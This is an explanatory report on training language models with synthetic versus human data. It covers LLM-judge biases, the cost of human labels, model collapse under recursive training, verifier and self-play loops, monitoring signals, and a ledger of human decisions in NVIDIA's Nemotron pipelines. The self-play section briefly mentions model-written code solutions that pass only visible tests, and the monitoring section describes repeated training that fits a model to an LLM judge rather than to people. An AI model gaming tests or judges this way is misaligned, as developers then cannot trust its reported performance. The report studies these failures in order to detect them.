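The scoring probably mattered too. Ashok and May tested models against human labels from the same datasets as their human training data, which favours models trained on that data. Banerjee and colleagues used an LLM judge, which may favour models trained on text written by other models.

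Several studies suggest that LLM judges do lean this way:

- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine small models choose between human and machine summaries of about 100 words. They showed each pair in both orders. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and most favoured the machine's more often when the two had less wording in common. No people judged the summaries, so some of the machine's may really have been better.
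- *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) did include human judges. They found stories by people and by models largely indistinguishable in quality, while an LLM judge strongly preferred the models' stories. Neither the people nor the judge knew who had written them.
- *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with and without formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of five LLM judges chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did, though the test covered only 30 pairs.

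A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's own writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of small models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. For each pair of judges, they compared the win rate each judge gave its own student with the average of the rates both judges gave that student. For copies of Qwen trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers, the judges' rates for their own students exceeded that average by a mean of 27.9% of the average. This would happen if each judge gave its own student a 64% win rate and the other judge gave that student 36%. The excess varied with the models, and was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. It also grew with the share of synthetic data in training.

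Banerjee and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this bias by using a generator, training judge and final judge from different developers. Their final judge also agreed with two of the researchers about as often as those two agreed with each other. A preference for long answers can't explain the helpfulness result, because models trained on synthetic data averaged 82 tokens per answer, against 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3.

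The summary result is more doubtful. The judge's instructions put conciseness and clean formatting ahead of coverage and accuracy, and gave no credit for sounding human. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. A developer who wants fuller summaries might rank the models differently, and a larger blind comparison by human readers would be a better guide.

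### Pricing the 2024 results

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match 200 human ones. They trained models on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

score = a + b × ln(number of synthetic examples)

They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score and used the curve to find how many synthetic examples would reach the same score.

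At the 2026 helpfulness prices, 200 human examples cost $260, or $1.30 each. The table shows the cost of the extra synthetic examples at 1.02 cents each. It gives both the median and the mean because the estimates varied widely.

| Dataset | Median number needed | Cost | Mean number needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | $2 | 1,155 | $12 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | $61 | 17,333 | $177 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | $172 | 17,671 | $180 |
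| FairytaleQA | 36,901 | $376 | 281,951 | $2,876 |

The break-even point is about 25,500 synthetic examples, which also cost $260. Human data is therefore cheaper only on FairytaleQA. On WANLI, using the mean, each human example was equivalent to about 88 synthetic ones but cost 127 times as much. Human data would be cheaper there if it cost less than about 90 cents an example.

The FairytaleQA figure is very uncertain. The middle half of the estimates runs from about 15,000 synthetic examples, costing $154, to 813,000, costing almost $8,300. On a logarithmic curve, each further gain in score requires multiplying the amount of data, so a small error in the measured score can greatly change the estimate. Ashok and May advise against taking such large numbers literally. An estimate that large may mean that no amount of this synthetic data would match the human examples.

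Applying one task's prices to another is also only illustrative. The synthetic price is for a whole conversation with two candidate answers and 32 votes, while an example in WANLI is a short text with a label. If the judge had voted once instead of 32 times, a synthetic example would have cost about a twentieth of a cent and the median for FairytaleQA about $17, though the labels would probably have been less reliable.

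The "human" examples in WANLI are partly synthetic, because GPT-3 drafted them before crowdworkers revised and labelled them. The WANLI result therefore shows the value of people correcting a model's work, not of people writing everything themselves.

Careful human data can also cost much more than $1.30. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had at least three people rate each answer, and about half of all the ratings were left out of the final dataset. If each rating costs $1.30, an answer with three remaining ratings costs about $7.80. A developer comparing prices should therefore count the discarded ratings too. The expense may still be worthwhile, since the reward model that replaced NVIDIA's LLM judge was trained on this data.

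### What people notice that models miss

Paying a person to point out a mistake adds little if a model can already recognise it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) looked for mistakes that a model can't recognise.

The researchers started with answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model insert four kinds of errors, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts became one that deleted every account. They then asked two models to improve each faulty answer, with and without feedback explaining how to fix it. A model wrote this feedback in the style of a user. They also took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which users had complained about an answer.

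| Errors fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B, inserted errors | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Even vague feedback helped. When it said only that the answer was wrong, Qwen fixed about 60% of the inserted errors.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the two revised answers without seeing the feedback. For real complaints where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that answer in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. In the rest, it chose the unfixed answer or rated the two as equal. The answers written without feedback made more changes to style, which may have led the judge to favour them.

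Models were also worse at judging corrections they couldn't have made themselves. Gemini 3 Flash picked the corrected version of Qwen's answers 88% of the time when it could fix the same error without help, but 72% of the time when it needed feedback. A developer who has a model generate, grade and filter its own training data is therefore likely to miss errors the model can't fix without help. An LLM judge may also fail to credit human data for correcting these errors, which is another reason to be cautious about Banerjee and colleagues' scores.

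The results for real complaints are weaker than those for inserted errors. A model judged whether each revised answer had dealt with the complaint, and this criterion favours a revising model that has read the complaint. The judging model's verdicts agreed well with a person's on inserted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (kappa 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train a model on the feedback, so they haven't shown that the benefit would last beyond the corrected answer.

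The researchers' filter rejected about half of the real complaints because they reflected one user's wishes and so weren't useful for general training. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, a developer shouldn't train the model to make every pasta recipe vegan.

### Using very few human labels

In *ALMA* (2024), Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues at Meta tried to train a chatbot with as little human labelling as possible. They started with the pretrained version of Llama 3 8B, 5,000 example answers and 4,000 human scores for other answers. The model wrote new prompts and 200 answers to each, and a copy trained on the human scores picked the best answer for further training. They did this for ten rounds, with 50,000 new prompts each time.

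The final model won 22.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, after a correction for answer length. Meta's chatbot version of Llama 3 8B, which was trained on millions of human annotations, won 22.9%. Models did the scoring here as well. Yasunaga and colleagues don't claim that the two chatbots are equal at every task.

Most of ALMA's improvement came from the 5,000 example answers. On a set of five tests scored out of 10, the pretrained model averaged 4.00. Training on the example answers raised this to 7.94, and the ten rounds of synthetic data raised it to 8.22. The example answers were mostly synthetic too, because they came from the SFT dataset that Wang and colleagues had used, and about 93% of that dataset came from Mixtral and an early version of Nemotron-4 340B. ALMA therefore needed very little new human labelling, but it benefited from the work developers had already done to train those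 two models to follow instructions.

The process used 512 high-end processors for about five days, or roughly 61,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that costs about $123,000, enough to buy about 95,000 human comparisons at $1.30 each. A large laboratory with spare processors might still prefer this method, but a small developer should include the computing bill when comparing the method with human data.

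### Rules for choosing

These rules use Banerjee and colleagues' prices, and a developer should substitute its own.

1. Pay for a human-labelled test before buying training data. A set of 300 blind comparisons costs $390 and measures a win rate near 50% to within about six points. An LLM judge can handle the routine tests between human ones, but it should come from a different developer than the model that generated the data.
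2. Work out the break-even ratio. Divide the full cost of a usable human example by the full cost of a synthetic one. If the answer is 127, a human example has to do the work of more than 127 synthetic ones to be worth buying.
3. For general helpfulness or summaries, start with synthetic data if the training budget is $1,000 or less. Train on increasing amounts, and stop when the human-labelled test no longer improves or many more answers break off early.
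4. If the task has its own documents and conventions, add 125 to 200 human examples from that task, at a cost of $163 to $260. Train one model with them and one without. If they don't help, that alone doesn't rule out a much larger purchase, since Qwen needed thousands of human examples before it improved at summaries.
5. Once synthetic data stops helping, send people the examples that the automatic labels are most likely to have wrong, instead of splitting the budget by a fixed percentage. Xu and colleagues tested their routing method on two collections of preference data that Banerjee and colleagues also used. If people label 7% of 10,000 pairs, as in that test, and a machine labels every pair, the labels cost about $1,000, compared with $13,000 for human labels throughout.
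6. Find out how a human dataset was made before buying or downloading it. Votes that people cast for another purpose, as in SHP, are a poor substitute for ratings made under clear instructions.
7. Pay people even above the break-even price when they know something the model can't find out, such as whether its advice worked, or when a missed error could seriously hurt someone.

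## Training repeatedly on a model's own outputs

A developer who has trained a model on synthetic data can use that model to generate the next batch, train a new model on it, and repeat the process. Errors too small to matter in one round can build up over many. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety model collapse. Whether it happens depends mostly on what else the developer adds to each round, such as the original human data or a check that separates good outputs from bad ones.

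### Copying a bell curve 100 times

Suppose a population has an average height of 170 cm and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 cm. A developer measures 100 people and fits a bell curve using the sample's average and variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the sample average, and its square root is the standard deviation. The developer then draws 100 artificial heights from the curve, discards the real ones, fits a new curve to the artificial heights, and repeats the process.

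The expected variance shrinks by 1% each round because a sample's points are closer overall to their own average than to the true average, which makes the measured spread slightly too small. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

Unusual heights disappear first. In the original population, about 23 people in 1,000 are taller than 190 cm. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the average stays at 170 cm, only about one person in 2,000 is that tall. The average also drifts, because each sample's average is slightly off and the next round starts from it. After 100 rounds, it is typically about 8 cm from where it started.

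Dividing the sum of the squared distances by 99 instead of 100 removes the shrinkage on average. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance in any single run still eventually falls to zero. Random rises and falls multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. After enough rounds, nearly every run has almost no spread, while a few have so much that the average variance over all runs stays the same.

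This kind of collapse is slow when samples are large. With a million heights instead of 100, the expected variance would take about a million rounds to fall to 37% of its original value. Suresh and colleagues also calculated how long a word survives when a model only copies word frequencies. By their formula, a word that appears once in the original text has about an 84% chance of vanishing within ten rounds. For a word that appears ten times, the chance is about 18%, and for one that appears 100 times, it is practically zero. A word that has vanished can't return, because no later model is trained on it.

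### The *Nature* experiment

Language models add other errors to those from sampling. A model may be too simple to represent its data, or the training method may fit the data imperfectly. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the combined effect on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta:

1. They fine-tuned the model on a set of Wikipedia articles.
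2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original.
3. They trained the next model on the synthetic text, had it continue the same original blocks, and repeated the process for several generations.

The researchers measured how well each generation of the model predicted real Wikipedia text. In one version of the experiment, they trained later generations on none of the original text, and these models learned part of the task but predicted worse than the first model. In another, they mixed in a random 10% of the original text each time, and performance declined only slightly.

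Later generations produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote a repetitive list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Discouraging such repetition made the later models even worse, so repetition was not the cause of the collapse.

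The paper's mathematical results assume that each generation trains only on the newest model's output. (*Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed a misprint in the formula for this assumption.) A developer that keeps human data in its training set doesn't meet that condition. Even in the harsher version of the experiment, the models didn't work from generated text alone, because they were always given real text to continue.

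### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories, as large as the first, for training the next model. The error on test stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones.

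Adding data also makes the training set bigger, which might explain the difference. The researchers therefore replaced the data with a growing quantity of purely synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

A calculation for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, shows why keeping the old data matters. In the table, an error of 1 equals that of the first model, which trains only on real data.

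| Generation | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing synthetic set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

If each generation's data replaces the previous data, the new model inherits all the earlier errors and adds a full new one. If the developer keeps all the data, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total, so its random errors move the model only a tenth as far. Because the test measures squared error, the tenth batch adds only 1/100 as much error as the first. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64. This limit holds even though real data makes up only 1% of the total by the hundredth generation.

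The growing synthetic set does worse because it contains no data from earlier rounds to limit the model's drift. Its errors add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, a sum that grows slowly but without limit. If the set grows faster, the total error can stay bounded. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows this for estimating the centre of a bell curve. If each generation draws twice as many points as the last, the expected squared error never exceeds twice that of the first estimate. A biased fitting method needs even faster growth to keep the error bounded.

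Both remedies take a lot of computing, since the hundredth model in the table trains on 100 times as much data as the first. Details can also be lost even when the average error stays within a limit. In another experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, image models trained on pictures of celebrities' faces got worse even when the researchers kept all the data, though much more slowly than when they replaced the old data. The faces generated by later models still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

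### Disputes over a safe amount

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that a model can stop improving as its training set grows, even when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic, and that using a bigger model can make the problem worse.

This is consistent with the table, because a model whose error stays below a limit may still have stopped improving. Suppose 99% of the heights in a dataset come from a real population that averages 170 cm, and 1% come from a faulty generator whose heights average 180 cm. The estimated average will be 0.1 cm too high however many heights the developer collects, while real data alone would bring it ever closer to 170 cm. In the regression calculation, by contrast, the generator was trained on the real data, so a larger real dataset would have made the generator more accurate too.

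Researchers also mean different things by collapse. For *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Under some, any increase in error is collapse, while under others the error must grow without limit or rare cases must disappear. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

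Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can easily avoid the most catastrophic forms of collapse, because they don't normally delete their data and they try to improve its quality. They still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. Two of the four authors had worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they are partly defending their own result. But *Collapse or Thrive* also confirmed that replacing the data causes harm when fitting bell curves, estimating distributions by another method, and fine-tuning language models. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that keeping the data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

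The type of synthetic data may matter more than its share. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single round of training and found that rephrased web text mostly helped, while textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch often did harm, even when most of the mixture was natural text. Rephrasing preserves much of what the human author knew, so the text isn't limited to what the model learned in training, as it is when the model writes from scratch. Because the effect depends on the type, no single percentage of synthetic data is safe for every dataset.

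In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that in practice, collapse mostly affects models trained on their own unfiltered, repetitive output. Developers largely avoid it by mixing in human data, generating data with several different models, removing duplicates and filtering strictly.

### What a filter adds to the loop

The models in the experiments above trained on whatever their predecessors wrote. Filtering those outputs changes the result if the filter uses information that the generator lacks. For example, a model may solve a problem only once in ten attempts and be unable to identify the correct attempt. An answer key can be used to find it, and training on that attempt makes the right answer more likely next time.

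Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, argue that developers can keep gaining from synthetic data by selecting which examples to train on, and analyse when this works. They reason that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, so even an imperfect verifier can help. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), experiments have since found that a verified subset of synthetic data can be much better for training than the full unverified set. In some settings, the subset also beat the full human-written dataset.

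The verifier's quality matters more when training is repeated. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that, for linear regression, the benefit depends on the verifier's bias, its strictness and the amount of synthetic data.

The heights example shows how a biased verifier can help a model at first and then limit its improvement. Suppose a generator's heights have drifted to an average of 175 cm, still with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The verifier wrongly uses 172 cm as the average. It accepts every height of exactly 172 cm, about 95% of those 10 cm away and 61% of those 30 cm away. Each new generator copies the accepted heights perfectly, so there are no sampling errors.

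| Rounds of filtering | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175.0 cm | 10.0 cm |
| 1 | 174.7 cm | 9.5 cm |
| 9 | 173.5 cm | 7.1 cm |
| 91 | 172.3 cm | 3.0 cm |

The average improves, but it approaches the verifier's 172 cm rather than the true 170 cm. The spread also shrinks with each round. Because the filter is so lenient, a developer who inspected one round would hardly notice the narrowing, but nine rounds halve the variance.

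A verifier that accepts every correct answer equally avoids this direct pressure towards the middle, but it can still change the mix of problems in the training data. If a model solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 1% of the time, equal numbers of attempts at each will leave 90 solutions to easy problems for every solution to a hard one. A developer can counter this by setting a quota for hard problems and giving the model more attempts at them.

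### Loops that follow people's taste

People can also select the outputs used for training. An image generator may offer four pictures, and the one the user publishes may end up in the next model's training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated training on such choices pushes the model towards what those people prefer, even though the training data includes neither the rejected pictures nor any scores. In the paper's image experiments, which used simulated preferences, repeated training also amplified the biases in those preferences. Mixing in real data at every round helps keep the process stable.

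Repeated training can make a style dominant even if people only slightly prefer it. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are formal and half are casual, and people keep 60% of the formal ones and 50% of the casual ones for training the next model. If each new model reproduces the mix it trained on, the ratio of formal to casual answers grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. After ten rounds, 86% of the answers are formal, and after 20 rounds, 97%. Casual answers nearly disappear, although nobody asked for that and many users may still want them.

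The result is worse when the people choosing the synthetic data, or the data used for comparison, represent only part of the population. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that have little data and can't share it. A hospital that mostly treats young adults, for example, might keep only the synthetic patient records that resemble its own, and so discard realistic records of elderly patients as if they were errors. The paper shows that selecting data by such a narrow standard removes the variety that repeated training needs and drives the model towards collapse.

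### Why Nemotron-4's generators kept improving

NVIDIA's work on Nemotron-4 340B shows how models and their training data can improve together over successive rounds. Mixtral generated the first batch of training data. An early Nemotron trained on that batch outperformed Mixtral by a wide margin, and then generated better data for the second batch.

The loop kept gaining new information from outside. NVIDIA was still pretraining the base model, so each round of post-training started from a version trained on more text, most of which presumably came from people. The company's human examples, real users' prompts, answer keys and human-trained reward model also added information.

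NVIDIA's report doesn't show how far the loop would have gone with a fixed base model. There are signs that repetition alone brings diminishing returns. In the last stage, the developers ran three rounds of preference training, each starting from the model that the previous round had produced:

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions exactly | 61.7% | 78.2% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
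| School mathematics problems | 88.5% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| Programming | 67.1% | 70.7% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, except in programming, where the score fell and then rose again. NVIDIA says the model kept improving with more rounds, but its scores on instruction following and MT-Bench had levelled off or slipped by the third round.

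NVIDIA made programming exercises with a loop that relied more on its own outputs. A model altered a small number of good examples to create new tasks and solutions, and an LLM judge kept those it rated as correct and good enough. The model then altered these to create more. After removing duplicates and filtering, NVIDIA had about 800,000 examples. Training on them raised the base model's score on a programming test from 57.3% to 70.7%.

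When NVIDIA then trained the model on general tasks, the score fell to 66.5%, although the training data still included 2% of the code examples. A model can therefore lose some of a skill even when the developer keeps some of the data used to teach it.

### Learning from a stronger model's corrections

A model can also be trained on its own outputs with a stronger model scoring them, a method called on-policy distillation. The weaker model writes an answer, and the stronger one calculates the probability it would have given each token. The reward for a token is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the stronger model's probability to the weaker model's. If the stronger model gives a token a 40% chance and the weaker one gives it 10%, the reward is ln(4), or about 1.4. If the stronger model instead gives it 1%, the reward is about −2.3.

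This method helps with errors that build up within a long answer. A model that has only imitated good answers has not been trained on what to do after its own mistakes, so one bad step can lead to another. Corrections to its own attempts teach it to recover. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with recent forms of the method.

The stronger model supplies the outside information here. When the two models agree on a token, the reward is zero, even if both are wrong. The weaker model can therefore improve only until it matches its teacher, unless the developer adds another source of reward or a better teacher.

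### Models that grade themselves

A self-grading model writes several answers, chooses the best and trains on it. This can improve the model at first, even without new facts. If a model can recognise a clear explanation but only occasionally writes one, training on its best attempts makes it write them more often. The gains stop when the model can no longer distinguish its best attempts from its usual ones.

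The review *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that self-refinement, in which a model revises its own text, usually stops helping within a few rounds. Models often fail to correct an error even when told where it is. Self-evaluation can also reinforce a mistake when the model reasons badly about its answer. This evidence concerns revising answers as well as training on them, so it doesn't show exactly when a self-grading training loop will stall. Meta's ALMA also improved little over ten rounds of synthetic data, although its grader had learned from human scores.

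When a model grades its own outputs, training on them can also amplify its biases. If it rates confident answers slightly too highly, the next version will write more of them. Each round can add to the effect unless the developer corrects the grading.

Developers can make self-grading more useful by giving the grader information that the model didn't have when it wrote its answer. Lambert describes how the software company Cursor did this when training its Composer 2.5 coding model. A copy of the model reviewed the model's coding attempts using a list of common bugs, and Cursor used the copy's comments in training along with other signals, such as whether the code was correct. The list and the correctness checks added information that the model had not used when it wrote the code.

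### Self-play in mathematics and code

In self-play, a model creates its own challenges. Game-playing programs have long learned this way, by playing against copies of themselves. The rules of Go determine who won, so the program gets a reliable result from every game without a human judge.

For code, one copy of a model can write a small program and an input, and a second copy can predict the output. A computer then runs the program to find the correct answer. The first copy should write tasks that the second solves only some of the time, because the second learns nothing when all its attempts get the same score.

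Running a program shows what it outputs but not whether the task was worth learning. The models may drift towards odd puzzles that are hard to solve but have little to do with the software people need. A set of real programming tasks can keep the practice useful, and hidden tests can catch solutions that pass only the visible tests.

Mathematics offers a similarly strong check when a model writes proofs in a formal language, because a proof checker can test every step. But the checker doesn't test whether the formal statement captures the intended question, or whether the theorem is interesting. That requires human judgement or other tests.

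For problems in ordinary language without an answer key, a developer may treat the model's most common answer as correct. This works if the right answer is already the most common. But suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, makes one particular mistake 50% of the time, and gives scattered wrong answers the other 20%. With enough attempts, the mistake will almost always be the most common answer. Training on it will make it more frequent, so the model will appear more consistent while becoming less accurate.

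Even with a reliable verifier, qualities it doesn't check can drift. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read.

### Signs to monitor

A developer running any of these loops should save the first model and a set of real data that never enters training. Comparing each generation only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. In the bell curve example, a 1% fall in variance would be hard to detect after one round, but the expected fall after ten rounds is about 10%.

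Variety is the easiest thing to track. The developer can give every generation of the model the same prompts, the same number of times and with the same settings, then count the different openings, topics and solution methods in the answers. The developer can also use the first model to calculate how probable the later models' text is, as Shumailov and colleagues did. If the first model assigns a high probability to a growing share of the text, the range may be narrowing. A growing number of passages with extremely low probability may be a sign of accumulating errors, although a model that has learned something new will also produce some.

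Rare cases need their own tests, because average scores may barely change when they disappear from a model's outputs. *SynthSentry* (2026), which describes a way to detect synthetic text in training data, cites theoretical work showing that collapse removes rare cases rather than degrading all outputs equally. It also notes that a language model can stay fluent while getting facts wrong. A developer might therefore keep separate test questions on uncommon diseases, minority dialects or little-used programming languages.

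Detecting a change in how often rare cases appear in a model's output takes large samples. If 1% of the first model's stories involve a character who uses a wheelchair, a sample of 10,000 stories should contain about 100. A fall to 60 in a later model's sample would be clear evidence of a change. A sample of 500 should contain about five, and a fall to three could easily be chance.

Comparing an LLM judge's scores with fresh human ratings shows whether repeated training is fitting the model to the judge's preferences rather than people's. Suppose the judge prefers the first three generations to the original model in 60%, 70% and 80% of comparisons, while people prefer them in 59%, 64% and 62%. The gap has grown from 1 point to 18, and the third generation improves on the second only in the judge's scores. With 300 human comparisons per generation, an 18-point gap is too large to be due to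 chance.

The human ratings need to stay separate from the training loop. Raters should assess answers to new prompts without seeing the judge model's verdict, and the developer shouldn't train the judge on those ratings. The sample also has to be large enough. Trained annotators assessed Nemotron-4's answers to 136 prompts for NVIDIA, which is a useful outside check, but with 136 comparisons, a preference rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

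If the gap widens, the developer should stop generating data with the current judge and find out what people dislike about the answers it favours. If variety or rare cases decline, the developer can go back to an earlier generation, restore more of the original data and collect new examples of what is missing. The latest model may no longer be able to produce those examples.

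## Counting the human judgement left in real pipelines

Developers often describe training data by the share that models generated. That figure counts examples, but one human decision may affect a single example or a million. Counting the decisions gives a better idea of how much control people still have.

### A ledger of decisions

The ledger has a line for each of the six tasks a person can do in a pipeline: writing prompts, writing answers, judging answers, writing rules, setting filters and auditing the result. Each line records four things.

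1. Who decided. "Humans" is too vague, because a hired nurse, a chatbot user and the engineer who built the pipeline know different things and want different things.
2. How many decisions they made, and how many examples those decisions affected. An engineer who sets a filter's cut-off makes one decision, even if it removes 100,000 examples.
3. How recently they decided. A rater in 2023 chose between answers from the models of 2023, and may have been reacting to faults that newer models no longer have.
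4. Whether they could have changed the outcome. One test is to imagine that they had decided the opposite. If the training data would have stayed the same, they had no control over it. An auditor who reads 200 examples after training has finished, and can't order any repairs, gets a "no" on this line.

The ledger should also record how each judgement reached the data. Judgement is direct when a person looks at the item itself, as a rater does when comparing two answers that the model will train on. It is inherited when a person judged something else earlier and a dataset or model carries that judgement over. Sources of inherited judgement include old ratings, prompts that users typed for their own purposes, and the training of a teacher model. Judgement is delegated when a person writes a rule, such as an answer key or a rubric, and a machine applies it.

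The same rating can be counted more than once. A rater's score is a direct judgement of one answer, but once a reward model has learned from it, it also influences the model's scores for new answers, where it counts as inherited judgement. Many labels also combine types of judgement. When an LLM judge applies a rubric, the rubric is delegated judgement, but the judge's interpretation of a word such as "polite" is inherited judgement, learned from people during training.

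### Nemotron-4 340B

NVIDIA gives enough detail about Nemotron-4 to fill in most of the ledger:

| Place | Who decided | Number of decisions | When | Could they change the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Chatbot users, authors of older datasets, NVIDIA's staff | Not stated for real prompts; some of about 3,000 topics | 2023 or earlier for users | Users only unknowingly; staff, yes |
| Answers | Annotators | About 10,000 examples | Not stated | Yes, one example at a time |
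| Judging | Raters | About 10,000 examples | For this project | Yes, through the reward model |
| Rules | NVIDIA's staff | Not stated | During the project | Yes, thousands of examples at a time |
| Filters | NVIDIA's staff | A few cut-off scores | During the project | Yes, thousands of examples at a time |
| Audit | Trained annotators | Answers to 136 prompts | After training | Not stated |

The last line is about the finished model. In its account of the pipeline, NVIDIA doesn't report how many training examples people read as a check.

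The company's claim that over 98% of the data was synthetic agrees with its other figures. Post-training used about 800,000 coding examples, 200,000 general SFT examples, 160,000 preference pairs for DPO and 300,000 for the method that followed. These add up to 1.46 million, and people annotated about 20,000 of them. But the human share depends on what is counted:

| What is counted | Human share |
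|---|---|
| All examples | 20,000 of 1,460,000 (1.4%) |
| All examples outside the coding stage | 20,000 of 660,000 (3%) |
| General SFT examples | 10,000 of 200,000 (5%) |
| Preference pairs that a model trained on human ratings put in order | More than half of 460,000 |
| Prompts that people wrote | Not stated |

The human share more than triples between the first line and the third, although the amount of human work is the same. The number of human decisions also depends on the unit counted. If three people scored each of the 10,000 rated examples on five qualities, they made 150,000 judgements.

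The fourth line shows how widely the ratings affected training, and the reward model also helped to filter the data for SFT and DPO. If different instructions to the raters had reversed the reward model's ranking in 2% of the 300,000 pairs in the final method, 6,000 training pairs would have changed, which is more than half the number of examples that people rated.

The 98% figure also leaves out the work of people who wrote prompts. The 20,000 annotated examples make up almost all of the other 2%, so a real user's question paired with a model's answer must count as synthetic. NVIDIA mixed users' prompts with synthetic ones in what it calls a balanced ratio, but gave no numbers. It also used older datasets, including a 2015 set of questions about Wikipedia tables, and it's unclear whether the 20,000 examples include the human-written parts of these datasets.

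Some of the most important human decisions barely show up in these counts. NVIDIA staff removed potentially unsafe user prompts from the SFT data but kept them in the preference data, so that the model would learn to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. That choice affects how the model handles dangerous requests in general. Staff also wrote a few examples of tasks the model couldn't do, such as those that need internet access, then had a model generate a wide range of similar questions and a refusal for each.

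### Nemotron 3 Ultra

The newer reports list many more training examples but give less detail about the raters. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the supervised fine-tuning datasets with stated sizes total about nine million examples, most in mathematics and programming. A set of 100,000 human ratings would equal only about 1% of that total, but it could still strongly affect how the model responds to people.

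The prompts for ordinary conversation came from real people, through collections such as WildChat and LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. The model GLM-5 wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model chose the best. To extend the conversations, a model played the user, following strategies that people had written, such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. Human judgement therefore enters these examples through the prompts, the preferences built into the reward model and the written strategies, but no person has to read the examples themselves.

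For RLHF, NVIDIA built a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about two answers before scoring them. The company trained it to predict a score for each answer and a ranking of the two. It says it used more training data than before, but in describing this model it doesn't report the number of human ratings or who made them.

This reward model can also follow written principles. If a developer supplies some, it judges the answers against each one before reaching an overall verdict. Otherwise it judges them on general helpfulness. After each round of RLHF, NVIDIA tested the model on its own chat benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and assembled data to correct them. Developers could then change the principles without retraining the reward model or collecting new ratings, so the people who chose the principles could change the outcome quickly. The report doesn't count their decisions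 either.

Rules did much of the work elsewhere:

- For safety, NVIDIA matched each prompt to a written policy on how to respond, and a model wrote the answer. Translation into six languages turned 45,000 English examples into about 135,000.
- For circuit design, a model checked whether specifications matched the code, using criteria that people had defined. About 1.2 million examples passed this and other filters.
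- For software repair, a program rejected an agent's attempt if, for example, it edited the code but never ran any tests.

The safety translations are one of the few cases where the report mentions manual checks. A program translated each example back into English and discarded it if its similarity to the original was below 0.8. Staff then spot-checked the translations with the highest and lowest scores. Those checks can confirm that the filter catches obvious failures, but testing whether 0.8 was the right cut-off would have required reading translations that scored close to it, around 0.75 and 0.85.

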